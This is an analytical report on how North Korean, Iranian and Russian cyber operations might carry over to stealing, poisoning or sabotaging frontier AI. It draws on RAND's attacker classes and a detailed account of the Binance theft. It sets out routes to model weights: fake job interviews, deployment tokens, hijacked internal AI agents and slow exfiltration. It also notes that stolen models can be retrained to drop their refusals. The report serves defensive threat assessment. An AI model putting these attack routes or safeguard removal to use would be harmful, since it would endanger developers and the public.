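# What North Korean, Iranian and Russian cyber operations predict about their behaviour toward frontier AI

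## Three states and the ways they could act against frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies and computing sites that produce them. The United States and China own almost all of it. North Korea, Iran and Russia build no models that capable, but each has run state hacking operations for well over a decade. North Korean units rob banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, Iranian groups have wiped the computers of oil companies, and Russian intelligence officers have read the email of American government departments. Victims, police forces and security firms have published extensively on these operations, and that record is the best public evidence of how the three states might treat AI companies. They could steal models or the research behind them, damage the companies or their buildings, plant false material in training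 data, or use stolen models.

### What there is to steal, damage or corrupt

A large AI model is a file of numbers. During training, software feeds the model large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch, until the model predicts the data well. The finished numbers, called the model's weights, are the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported computing costs of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

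Someone who steals a model's weights avoids almost all the cost of training it. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, and also its architecture, the plan of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND notes that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights' structure. Paying customers reach a frontier model through the developer's servers, where the company can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. The developer cannot take back a stolen file or monitor its use on the thief's machines, and the thief can cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

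Running a frontier model for a small team of hackers or analysts would take only a few servers, though serving a country's population would take far more. Analysts count AI computing in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes, and a model of two terabytes (a round figure for illustration) would fill the memory of 25 H100s. CNews' *В России зафиксирован почти трехкратный рост стоимости внедрения ИИ* (2026) cites an estimate from the cloud vendor MWS Cloud that deploying a leading language model in Russia cost 38.8 million roubles on average in summer 2026, nearly triple the 13.7 million it cost in 2025. The higher price is still well under a million dollars, a small sum for a state.

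The size of the weights file also helps the defender, because copying terabytes out of a network takes time and should show up on a monitor. But customers use these models around the clock, so the developer cannot keep the weights on a system with no outside connection.

Research know-how is harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques that make models better or cheaper, such as a new architecture, a better way of cleaning data, or a training method that makes a finished model more useful. Through such techniques, the computing that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable techniques take only a few sentences to explain, so an eavesdropper could pick one up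 from a phone call or at a party. The 20 experts consulted for the report worried most about people, including employees who reveal things by accident.

An outsider may be able to corrupt training data without breaking into anything. Developers scrape much of it from the public web or buy it from commercial aggregators, so publishing pages that the scrapers will collect could be enough.

A foreign service can wreck data centres, the buildings that house the chips, or cut their power. In October 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), Ukrainian drones struck sites belonging to Sber and Yandex, Russia's two main AI developers, with roughly 11% of the country's data centre capacity between them. Full repairs could take six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the cloud customer data that the strikes affected.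 Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reported that the war has exposed AI data centres in Iran's neighbours to the same danger. An attack of this kind deprives the owner of months of computing, but it need not destroy a model, because a careful developer keeps copies of the weights elsewhere.

A foreign service can also reach a developer by bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting its own candidate hired, or going through a supplier. In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts rated tampering with open-source AI software as feasible for nearly every kind of attacker, because AI developers build on so much of it. Hardware has a narrower choke point, since almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from one chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

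### Weaker at AI, but able to break in

The three states are weaker in that they have no leading AI company and few advanced chips, and sanctions stop them from buying more chips through normal trade.

Russia, Iran and North Korea have far fewer AI chips than the United States and China. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch AI's data and measures chips by the power they use, puts China's share at around 11%. Training is even more concentrated. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used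 to train frontier models. Russia, Iran and North Korea share the small remainder with every other country. The chart covers only models in Epoch AI's database, so it would miss a secret military model, but the estimates would have to be badly wrong for the ranking to change.

Russia is the best documented of the three and the least far behind in AI. Its main models are Yandex's YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat. 凤凰网's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Russia's absence from the AI race, lists the supercomputers behind them, which run mostly on Nvidia's old A100 and V100 chips. The strongest has slipped below hundredth place in the TOP500, the world ranking of supercomputers. These machines all predate the worst of the sanctions, and Russia makes no advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Sberbank's chief executive,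 German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to ask about the best Chinese chips and left without a clear result. A new decree lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree.

Gref said in September that Russian models were about six months behind China's, which were about as far behind American ones (Компьютерра, *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем*, 2026). He mainly blamed a lack of computing power, which limits how many experiments developers can run at the same time. Anton Frolov, the head of generative AI at Sberbank, also put Russian models six months behind Chinese ones, and perhaps twelve behind the best American ones (Фещук, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, 2026). Both men work for Sberbank, which sells GigaChat, so a year is probably a low estimate of the gap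 with the United States.

Iran and North Korea are harder to measure because trustworthy counts of their AI chips are scarce, and a guess would be worse than no number. Both are probably well behind Russia, which has two large technology companies and a stock of Nvidia hardware from before 2022. But sanctions don't guarantee that any of the three will be short of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Iran and North Korea lack China's money and trade routes, but running one stolen model takes only dozens of chips.

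A shortage of chips affects what a state would most want to steal. Stolen weights can be used at once on modest hardware, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe has little value without the computing, data and engineers to follow it. On that reasoning, North Korea and Iran would prefer weights, or would steal research to sell to a richer buyer. Russia is harder to predict because it has engineers and some computing. If Gref is right that the number of experiments sets the pace, then Russian developers lack a record of which experiments worked at an American laboratory. Frolov said that coming second already lets Russian developers spend much less, and stealing such a record would save them more.

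A country that is behind in AI and has little computing also has little to lose if attacks on data centres become normal, while the United States has the most to lose. Sabotage is therefore an asymmetric strategy that lets the weaker side avoid competing where the stronger side is strong. The October strikes complicate this argument for Russia, because they showed that it has data centres worth attacking.

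This weakness does not carry over to hacking. Breaking into a company takes skilled people, patience and legal cover at home, and depends little on advanced chips. Russia has been good at this for decades and is among the world's strongest cyber powers.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

To compare attackers, RAND's 2024 report sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by how many people they could use, for how long and with how much money. It pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it.

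| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
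| OC4 | 100 people with skills in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

OC4 and OC5 operations also have resources that money alone cannot buy quickly. An OC4 operation has vast infrastructure already in place and the backing of a state that can shield its hackers from prosecution and intercept communications for them. An OC5 operation also has access that a state has built up over decades. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

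The classes describe operations, so one service can appear in several of them. A crude phishing email from a Russian officer, for example, is not an OC5 campaign. The placement of each state therefore depends on how sophisticated its best operations are and how often it can run them, and the definitions leave room for disagreement.

Russia routinely operates at OC4 and reaches OC5 in the few operations its leaders care about most. It has several competing services, including the foreign intelligence service (SVR) and military intelligence (GRU), with infrastructure and habits that date from the Soviet period. Its compromise of the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, showed the patience that OC5 requires. It is unclear whether Moscow would spend anything like a billion dollars on an operation against one AI company.

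RAND cites an alleged North Korean cyber budget of $400 million to $800 million a year, or 10% to 20% of the country's military budget. If all of it went on OC4 operations at the full $10 million each, it would pay for 40 to 80 a year, which is fewer than RAND attributes to the top nations but still a lot. A single OC5 operation at its ceiling would cost more than the whole yearly budget. North Korea therefore looks like an OC4 state that could reach OC5 only by concentrating nearly everything on one target for years. This estimate is crude and probably understates what North Korea could do, because RAND warns that a state with existing tools and infrastructure pays much less for each new attack than the full cost of building them.

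Iran fits best at the top of OC3, with its strongest groups in OC4. Its services lean on contractors, and many of their known break-ins have used stolen passwords and unpatched flaws, but they have the state protection that marks OC4. This is the least certain of the three placements.

A state in a middling class may still be able to steal research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts rated several routes to those secrets as feasible even for OC1 attackers, among them exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes work because of the defender's mistakes. An insider counts as OC3 regardless of who sent them, so a poor state that gets one person hired can avoid most of the hacking. AI agents that can do part of a hacker's work should also weaken the link between headcount and class. RAND defined the classes before such agents were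 very useful.

The scale's larger limitation here is that RAND built it to measure theft. RAND's 2024 report leaves out the poisoning of training data, and the scale doesn't cover a missile strike on a data centre, so Iran's rank among hackers is a very poor guide to what its drones can reach.

### From past operations to a forecast

Each of the seven case studies covers what the state wanted, how it got in, what the operation cost, what punishment followed, and which of those conditions would also hold if the target were an AI company. The motive carries over if attacking an AI company would serve the same goal, and the way in carries over if AI companies share the weakness the attackers used. Punishment matters because a state that was punished lightly last time has little reason to hold back.

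The Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres show how the check can fail. Ukraine wanted to hurt an enemy's economy, had drones that could reach the sites, and was already at war, so one more strike brought little extra punishment. In peacetime there would be much less reason to forecast such strikes, because the buildings would be just as fragile but hitting them would start a conflict.

Scholars disagree about how well a state's past operations predict its later ones. A more basic problem is that the public record contains only the operations that somebody detected and chose to disclose. According to RAND's report, most advanced hacking groups persist for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

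The public record also misses some kinds of attack more than others. A company notices when an attacker erases its computers, and a cryptocurrency exchange notices when its money is gone, but a spy who copies files and leaves may never be detected. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators expose nine in ten destructive attacks but only two in ten quiet break-ins. A state that had carried out ten of each would appear to have carried out nine destructive attacks and two break-ins, and so would seem to do far more sabotage than espionage. The record therefore probably understates the activity of Russian foreign intelligence the most, since it specialises in quiet copying. The record also overrepresents clumsy methods, because skilful ones more often go undetected. If no one has published proof that one of these states holds a stolen frontier model, that is only weak evidence that none does,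 because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may notice nothing.

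## North Korea's theft from Binance and the theft of model weights

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. It is probably the biggest cryptocurrency theft so far, and the FBI blamed North Korea within two days. Binance has published a fairly full account of how the hackers got in, and most of the steps would also work against a company that keeps model weights on its servers. It is less clear whether North Korea would try to steal weights, because they are much harder to turn into money than coins are.

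### From a bad download to the wallets

An exchange keeps customers' coins in wallets, which are accounts on a blockchain, a public ledger of transfers. Each transfer out of a wallet must be signed with that wallet's private key, a long secret number. Some wallets are "hot", meaning online, so that customers can withdraw coins at any hour. Binance has an internal service that signs transfers.

The operation began in June, according to Binance's incident report of 3 November, which *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026) quotes at length. An engineer on the wallet systems team was looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software on Macs. Binance's security staff caught it, replaced his computer and reset his passwords. By then the attackers knew his job and which colleagues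 worked on the wallets with him.

In September they went after a different engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that someone posing as a project director at a company that did not exist wrote to him on a genuine recruitment platform, where his profile mentioned Binance. He went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive. Then the interviewers asked him to download a folder of code as a test, and he did so on his work computer. The code hid malware so new that Binance's protection tools missed it.

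On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two more engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose computer held a deployment token. A deployment token is a credential that lets its holder start a container, a software bundle that can run on any of a company's servers. Anyone with the token could run their own code inside Binance's network.

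The attackers then waited nine days. On 29 October they logged into the other engineer's computer with stolen credentials, started a container and ran a script that let them use the signing service. They never needed the private keys, and Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted early on 30 October, reported no evidence that any had leaked. Ethereum, one of the main blockchains, lets an account give a program the right to act for it without handing over the key. The attackers used the signing service to give their own program that right over a hot wallet.

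The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs reconstructed the last stage of the theft from the public ledger, and Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* gives its timeline. About 36 hours before the theft, the thieves drew three small sums from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from. They tested their code on one wallet and began the main theft about four hours later. They took 233 million units of the coin XRP from five hot wallets in four minutes, and reached the bitcoin eleven minutes after that. Their software destroyed its own traces as it ran.

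Parts of this account may still change. Binance first blamed one engineer's laptop, then four days later described three engineers and an AI tool. Having lost $6 billion, the company also has a reason to present the thieves as brilliant. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, called every step except the use of Binance's AI tool a classic one, including the fake recruiter and a deployment permission that was too broad. His company sells software for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, so he has his own reason to stress the human side, but the published sequence of events supports his view.

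### The denial and the price North Korea paid

The FBI's statement of 31 October attributed the theft to a North Korean campaign that it calls TraderTraitor. Security companies' names for the group include Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces (Muncaster, *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea's TraderTraitor*, 2026). Kim Yo-jong, the sister of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, called the finding a "grave political provocation" (The Korea Herald, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026). That denial is weak evidence, since North Korea would gain from denying the theft whether or not it was guilty. The FBI published the addresses where the thieves held the coins, so outsiders can trace them and check part of the case.

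Binance also said that it had blocked 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea during 2026, but didn't define a threat. Muncaster cites an estimate by the blockchain analysts Elliptic that about $3.25 billion of the coins stolen in October were in a form that no issuer could freeze. If each threat was a separate attempt and the October theft was the 58th, that is about $56 million per attempt. Binance had the largest loss of any victim, so this figure overstates the return from an average attempt on an average exchange. But a group that can fail 57 times and then steal billions has no reason to stop after a few failures, so a long run of blocked attacks on an AI company wouldn't show that the attackers are giving up.

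The operation was probably cheap. It needed a handful of skilled people for five months, some invented identities and at least one piece of new malicious software. That fits RAND's OC4 class, which covers operations costing up to $10 million. Even at $10 million, the coins that issuers could not freeze were worth more than 300 times the cost, before launderers took their share.

North Korea's punishment was light. American agencies named the culprit, published the addresses and asked the industry to block them, and coin issuers and other companies froze about $2.9 billion. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, doubts that even the freezing hurt Pyongyang much. He told Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, that TraderTraitor passes stolen coins at once to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and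 that the launderers then bear the risk. But few criminal groups could pay up front for billions of dollars in coins, and if the deal was for a percentage, North Korea shares the loss when companies freeze them. Elliptic also found that about $439 million of the coins had not moved by the start of November. North Korea probably lost something to the freezing, though it still made far more than it had from any earlier theft.

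### The same method at Bybit and Drift

The method was in use before the Binance theft, so a forecast need not rest on that theft alone. On 21 February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, a record at the time, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for that theft too. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which the security company wrote on the day, compared it with thefts at WazirX in July 2024 ($230 million) and Radiant Capital in October 2024 ($50 million). In all three the attackers left the financial code alone and tampered with what staff saw on their screens, so that people unknowingly approved the wrong transaction. The thieves obtained the signatures they needed from several people at Bybit, even though the coins were in "cold" storage, away from the internet.

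According to Trail of Bits, hackers from North Korea's military intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, have refined a routine through repeated use. They pick out system administrators, developers and finance staff, invent a story for each (often a job offer) and approach several people in the same company at once.

The theft of about $280 million from the trading platform Drift on 1 April 2026 took more patience. The Record's *'It reads like a spy novel'*, drawing on Drift's own account, reports that members of a supposed trading company introduced themselves to Drift staff at a cryptocurrency conference six months earlier. They knew the technology well and had work histories that checked out. They met Drift's staff again at conferences in several countries, discussed trading strategies with them in a group chat for months, signed up as customers and deposited $1 million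 of their own money. The people who met Drift's staff in person were not North Korean. Barnhart's contacts believe that two of the three front men did not know what they were part of, and that the third probably infected Drift on purpose. When the theft began, someone deleted the whole chat.

Investigators linked the Drift theft to a different North Korean group, AppleJeus, and to the earlier Radiant Capital theft. So at least two groups work this way, and other North Korean hackers probably do too. Drift suspects that a staff member copied a folder of code shared by the trading company, much as Binance's engineer was infected through a folder of code in his job test. Developers routinely copy other people's code, which makes it a very good lure.

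These groups also attack companies outside the cryptocurrency industry when that gives them another way to reach their targets. Researchers attributed the 2023 supply-chain attack on 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses, to AppleJeus. In a supply-chain attack, hackers enter their targets through software the targets trust.

### How much North Korea has stolen

No single series gives North Korea's takings year by year, and the available totals come from different counters with different methods.

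| Period | Estimated theft | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2023 | $3 billion | United Nations investigators, cited by The Record |
| 2025 | More than $2 billion | The Record |
| 2026, to early November | At least $7.3 billion | Sum of the thefts from Binance, Bitget, KelpDAO and Drift |
| 2021 to 2026 | More than $13 billion | Chainalysis, cited by Greig |

Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, blames North Korea for almost 90% of all losses to cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. By its count, the average reported loss per North Korean attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. These averages can mislead because the Binance theft alone accounts for nearly half of the six-year total. However, OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026) records a theft of only about $100,000 from a company that makes cryptocurrency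 wallets. A theft this small suggests that North Korean hackers have teams to spare for less lucrative targets.

The stolen money also affects what North Korea could afford to spend on an operation against an AI company. An OC5 operation at RAND's $1 billion ceiling would cost more than the country's entire alleged annual cyber budget. The unfrozen Binance coins would cover it if the leadership chose to spend them that way and the launderers did not take too large a cut. North Korea would still need years to build the access that OC5 also requires. American officials say that the proceeds of these thefts go to the country's weapons programmes, where competition for funds must be fierce.

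### The same steps inside an AI company

An attacker who wanted model weights could follow the Binance sequence closely until the last step.

Engineers at AI companies install the same kinds of developer tools as engineers at exchanges, so a tampered download could reach them too. The June infection was most useful to the thieves because it showed them who did what. At an AI company much of that is already public, because researchers sign papers and engineers describe their jobs on recruitment sites, so attackers might not need an earlier infection to learn it.

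The fake job offer would carry over best to the theft of model weights. Companies compete hard for people who can build and run large models, so an approach from an unknown recruiter would not seem unusual. Segal points out that a coding interview consists of downloading someone else's code and running it, and that anyone who claims to have a reliable way to recognise a fake one is guessing. He adds that an employee who suspects the test was a trap can report it only by admitting to job-hunting on a company laptop. Segal does not know whether this happened at Binance, but employees would have the same reason to stay quiet at any company whose staff might leave for a rival. North Korea also gets its own people hired under false identities, which can give it the same access without tricking anyone into running malicious code.

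Segal calls Binance the first large incident in which the victim's own AI tools appear in the public record. An AI agent that reads files, searches messages and runs commands for an employee may do the same for an intruder who has taken over that employee's computer, unless something checks the request. An AI developer probably gives its agents more to do than an exchange does, since it builds them and has good reason to try them on its own work. It may also watch them more closely. Which matters more will vary by company, but an intruder could probably ask an AI developer's agents to do more things than an exchange's.

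A deployment token like Binance's could also expose model weights. Companies commonly run software in containers on large groups of servers, and servers that run a model must load its weights from storage. An intruder whose token could start a container on those servers could therefore read the weights, if the company had put no further barrier in the way. AI companies may be no more careful than Binance was. Binance guards billions of dollars, a hacker had already got away with more than $100 million there in 2022, and it knew that North Korea was trying to get in. It still left the token on an engineer's laptop, which the attackers had infected four months earlier.

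The two thefts differ at the last step. The Binance thieves moved $6.3 billion by sending a few short instructions to the signing service, without copying anything large, because the wealth was an entry in a ledger and they only had to change it. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be using the model on the company's own servers without paying, which would last only until somebody noticed. To keep the model, thieves would have to copy out the whole file.

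The Binance thieves needed about fifteen minutes to reach the bitcoin. Copying a two-terabyte model, the illustrative size used earlier, in that time would take a steady 18 gigabits per second, which an alert company should notice. Copying it over the nine days that the thieves spent waiting would take about 20 megabits per second, roughly the speed of an ordinary home connection. The slower transfer would be easier to hide, though limits on data leaving the network would make even that difficult. North Korean groups have shown that they can wait for months, but so far they have done so before a quick theft. There is much less evidence that they can copy a large amount of data over a long period without being noticed.

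### What a thief can do with a stolen model

North Korea already has buyers for stolen coins. If Barnhart is right, Chinese launderers take the coins within hours and North Korea has its money soon after. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions across some 12,000 wallets in the first days after the Binance theft, with the funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. But no exchange quotes a price for model weights, and the launderers who buy stolen bitcoin have no obvious use for a file that needs a rack of AI chips to run.

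Weights have some advantages for a thief, however. Companies froze nearly half of the coins stolen from Binance, but nobody can freeze a stolen file or take it back. The thief can sell it more than once and still keep a copy. The owner may not know about the theft for a long time, whereas Binance's losses were visible on public ledgers within minutes.

Stealing weights would also leave no money trail, which investigators have relied on heavily to blame North Korea for thefts. According to Trail of Bits, the independent investigator known as ZachXBT tied the Bybit theft to North Korea through test transactions and connected wallets. Investigators linked the Drift and Radiant Capital thefts partly by tracing the money. If a thief quietly copied a weights file, investigators would have only the traces on the victim's machines, and the Binance thieves took care to destroy those. Weights are therefore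 safer to steal than cryptocurrency for a state that fears blame, though North Korea has shown little sign of fearing it.

For an intelligence service that steals to raise money, the case for stealing model weights depends on whether it could sell them, ransom them or use them to steal more.

A buyer of stolen model weights would not pay more than it would cost to get an equally good model some other way. Even a thief who sold Gemini Ultra for the nearly $200 million that its training reportedly cost in computing would have earned only about as much as the average North Korean cryptocurrency attack of 2026. Today's leading models cost more to train, but a buyer would expect a steep discount because the weights come without engineers or updates, carry a serious legal risk, and lose value each time a better model comes out. They also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

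A government might pay more for stolen weights than the model cost to train, because it would be buying time. Russia is the most obvious candidate, because it is probably at least a year behind the best American models and has enough chips to run one that it could not afford to train. Chinese developers are closer behind and have less to gain. But there are only a handful of possible buyers, and a seller would have to approach them one at a time and hope that none of them talked. It would make more sense for a buyer to order the theft and agree the price beforehand, so that North Korea would be a contractor and would not have to find a buyer afterwards.

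**Extortion.** The thieves could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. Publication would give the developer's product to every competitor and let anyone remove the safeguards. But even if the developer paid, it could never be sure that the thieves had deleted their copy, and sanctions would make it legally dangerous for an American company to pay North Korea. A ransom note would also reveal the theft, giving up the chief advantage of stealing weights, which is that the victim may not notice. TraderTraitor's usual thefts are profitable partly because they need no cooperation from the victim once the coins have moved.

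North Korea could run a stolen model itself, out of its developer's reach, and use it to rob more exchanges. How much this would help depends on how much the AI the thieves already have limits their work, which for the Binance theft seems to be very little. Segal says of the attackers' steps that "None of it required a model". Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought the laundering ran on ordinary automation supervised by people, and probably not on an AI agent.

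Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make thefts like this much worse soon. The Zerion case partly supports this, because the hackers used AI to write convincing messages and impersonate people, though the sum was tiny. A stronger model might help most with malicious software that security tools do not yet recognise, the rarest element of the Binance theft. It could also run many fake recruiters at once.

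On rough numbers, this seems the best of the three financial reasons. If a better model raised North Korea's 2025 takings by a tenth, the gain would be about $200 million a year, as much as a sale might bring in once. The tenth is a made-up figure, however, and thieves can already download open-weight models for free, so the stolen model's value to them is only the extra money it brings in over a free one.

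All three reasons have to outweigh the case for sending the same people to rob another exchange, which brings in money within days through buyers who already exist. A team that spends five months on an AI company gives up five months of robbing exchanges, which looks like a poor trade on current numbers. It would look better if exchanges became much harder to rob, or if a government agreed to buy the weights. The Reconnaissance General Bureau is also a military intelligence service, and its superiors could tell the same hackers to take weights for reasons unrelated to revenue.

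For hackers who want money, reaching an AI company's customers is a better reason to break in than stealing its weights. The Binance operation started with an engineer looking for an AI coding tool. Developers at exchanges install such tools on the computers that hold their credentials, and they let the tools read files and run commands. Hackers who could put malicious code into a popular tool would get into many exchanges at once, without fake recruiters. The 3CX attack also went through a software supplier. Judging by the thefts so far, this is the most likely way North Korea would attack an AI developer for profit. The developer's weights would be a secondary target, worth copying if they were easy to reach.

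## North Korea's remote workers and insiders at AI companies

Besides using fake recruiters to trick employees, as it did with Binance's engineer, North Korea places its own programmers in remote jobs at Western companies under stolen names. Their wages help to fund the state. American prosecutors have brought several cases against the people who run and assist this scheme. In one, the employer was a defence contractor that builds AI equipment.

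### From a stolen name to a salary

A June 2025 indictment (Justice Department, 2025) describes one group that got jobs at more than 100 American companies between 2021 and October 2024. Its members looked up more than 700 Americans on a paid online background-check service to confirm their birth dates and Social Security numbers before using them. They then forged driving licences with an American's details and the overseas worker's photograph, so an interviewer who compared the licence with the face on a video call would have seen a match.

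Newer teams use AI in job interviews. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a North Korean cell that relied on AI this way. The FBI has also warned employers about applicants who swap their faces on live video, which could let one fluent interviewee win jobs under several names.

Once hired, the worker needs the company's laptop to appear to be in the United States, so they give the employer the home address of an American helper, who keeps the laptop switched on and connected. A home with many of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The helper installs remote-control software or plugs in a KVM switch, a device that relays the screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet. The worker then does the job from China, Russia or North Korea.

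The employer pays wages into accounts that the group controls, and the group moves most of the money abroad. The group pays its helpers little. Its American manager, Kejia Wang, sent one Californian host about $18,700 over eleven months, with payment notes such as "CA laptops".

Some workers also copy source code or other company data and demand money to keep it private. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused North Korea of such extortion when he announced new sanctions in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

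### How much the scheme earns

The press most often reports that North Korea's remote workers have earned $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, an estimate that Fortune (2025) attributes to the United Nations. Fortune also cites a defector who put each worker's quota at $10,000 a month. If every worker exactly met that quota, the UN range would imply about 2,100 to 5,000 workers, which fits the American government's statement that there are thousands. Both the UN range and the quota are uncertain, so this calculation shows only that they are compatible.

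Prosecutors have documented far smaller sums. NE Herald's *North Korea's high-tech crime ring busted* gives the totals from November 2025 court filings, and *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) gives those from an October 2026 indictment.

| Case announced | Companies | Revenue | Revenue per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More than 100 | At least $5 million | About $50,000 |
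| November 2025 | More than 136 | Over $2.2 million | About $16,000 |
| October 2026 | About 70 | Over $3 million | About $43,000 |

The three cases add up to about $10 million over several years, or 4% of the UN's lowest estimate for a single year. Either investigators have exposed a small part of the scheme or the UN estimate is too high. The raids make the first explanation more likely. Federal agents began searching the June 2025 group's farms in October 2024, and in September 2026 they still found more than 40 suspected farms in Texas alone. They seized about 187 devices there, according to the Justice Department (2026).

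The scheme's revenue per company is well below an American programmer's yearly salary, so many of these jobs probably end within months. Even at the top of the UN range, the scheme earns little compared with North Korea's other sources of income. The Binance theft brought in as much as the scheme would in ten years. But the scheme needs people who can hold down a programming job, and they are easier to find than people who can rob an exchange.

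### The defence contractor in California

The contractor, called Company C in court papers, received two applications for remote engineering jobs on 7 December 2023. They were in the names of Lan Duc N. and William D., two Americans whose identities the group had stolen. Until two weeks earlier, a Massachusetts semiconductor distributor had employed a worker under Lan Duc N.'s name, paying about $118,000. Company C hired both applicants in January 2024 and a third false employee, under the name Christopher M., in February.

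The three laptops went to homes in New Jersey, New York and California. On 19 January Zhenxing Wang, another helper, installed two remote-control programs on Lan Duc N.'s machine. Kejia Wang was more careful with the California laptop, telling the host at first to install nothing and then to attach a KVM switch. The host added remote-control software only on 30 March. Company C fired Christopher M. four days later, and the wages of all three stopped at about the same time.

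Between 19 January and 2 April, someone overseas used Lan Duc N.'s laptop to download technical files from Company C's servers. Some fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting military technology, and the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang* describes these as clearly marked. Prosecutors date the downloads from the day the remote-control software was installed.

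Company C paid the three fake employees about $77,000 and spent another $106,200 on lawyers and cleaning up its systems. The group made a profit while gaining access to export-controlled files.

The indictment has five conspiracy counts, covering wire and mail fraud, money laundering, identity theft, damage to protected computers, and violation of the sanctions on North Korea. None is for espionage or trade secret theft. Prosecutors described the purpose as finding jobs and raising revenue. They did not say in either charging document where the files went, or name the person who downloaded them.

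In April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, a judge sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months. The other eight defendants live abroad, in places including China, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, and remain free. The threat of prison is a serious deterrent to Americans who host laptops for the scheme, but it does little to deter the programmers or the officials who collect their wages.

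### Wages or secrets

There is strong evidence that the scheme exists to earn money. Kim Ki Hyok, whom the Treasury sanctioned in October 2026, leads a team of workers in Russia and is responsible for making sure they meet their earnings targets. He sent at least $500,000 home. The victims in that month's indictment included companies in healthcare, retail and manufacturing. These are roughly the kinds of companies any programmer looking for remote work would apply to, whereas a service collecting military or AI technology would have applied elsewhere.

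The Company C case is the best evidence for planned theft, but it has other explanations. The court papers list cleared defence contractors (companies with government permission to hold secrets) among the employers the group looked for, but such contractors also hire a lot of programmers. Someone who wanted only a salary would have no need to copy marked files and risk losing the job, but someone who might later demand a ransom would have a reason to. New engineers also tend to download a great deal in their first weeks. In Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025), a senior FBI official said that at least one government contractor had fallen for the hiring scheme and that others might be at risk. That is little evidence of technology theft for a scheme that has reached hundreds of companies, though the record probably misses some cases, because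 a worker who reads documents with a valid login may leave no noticeable trace.

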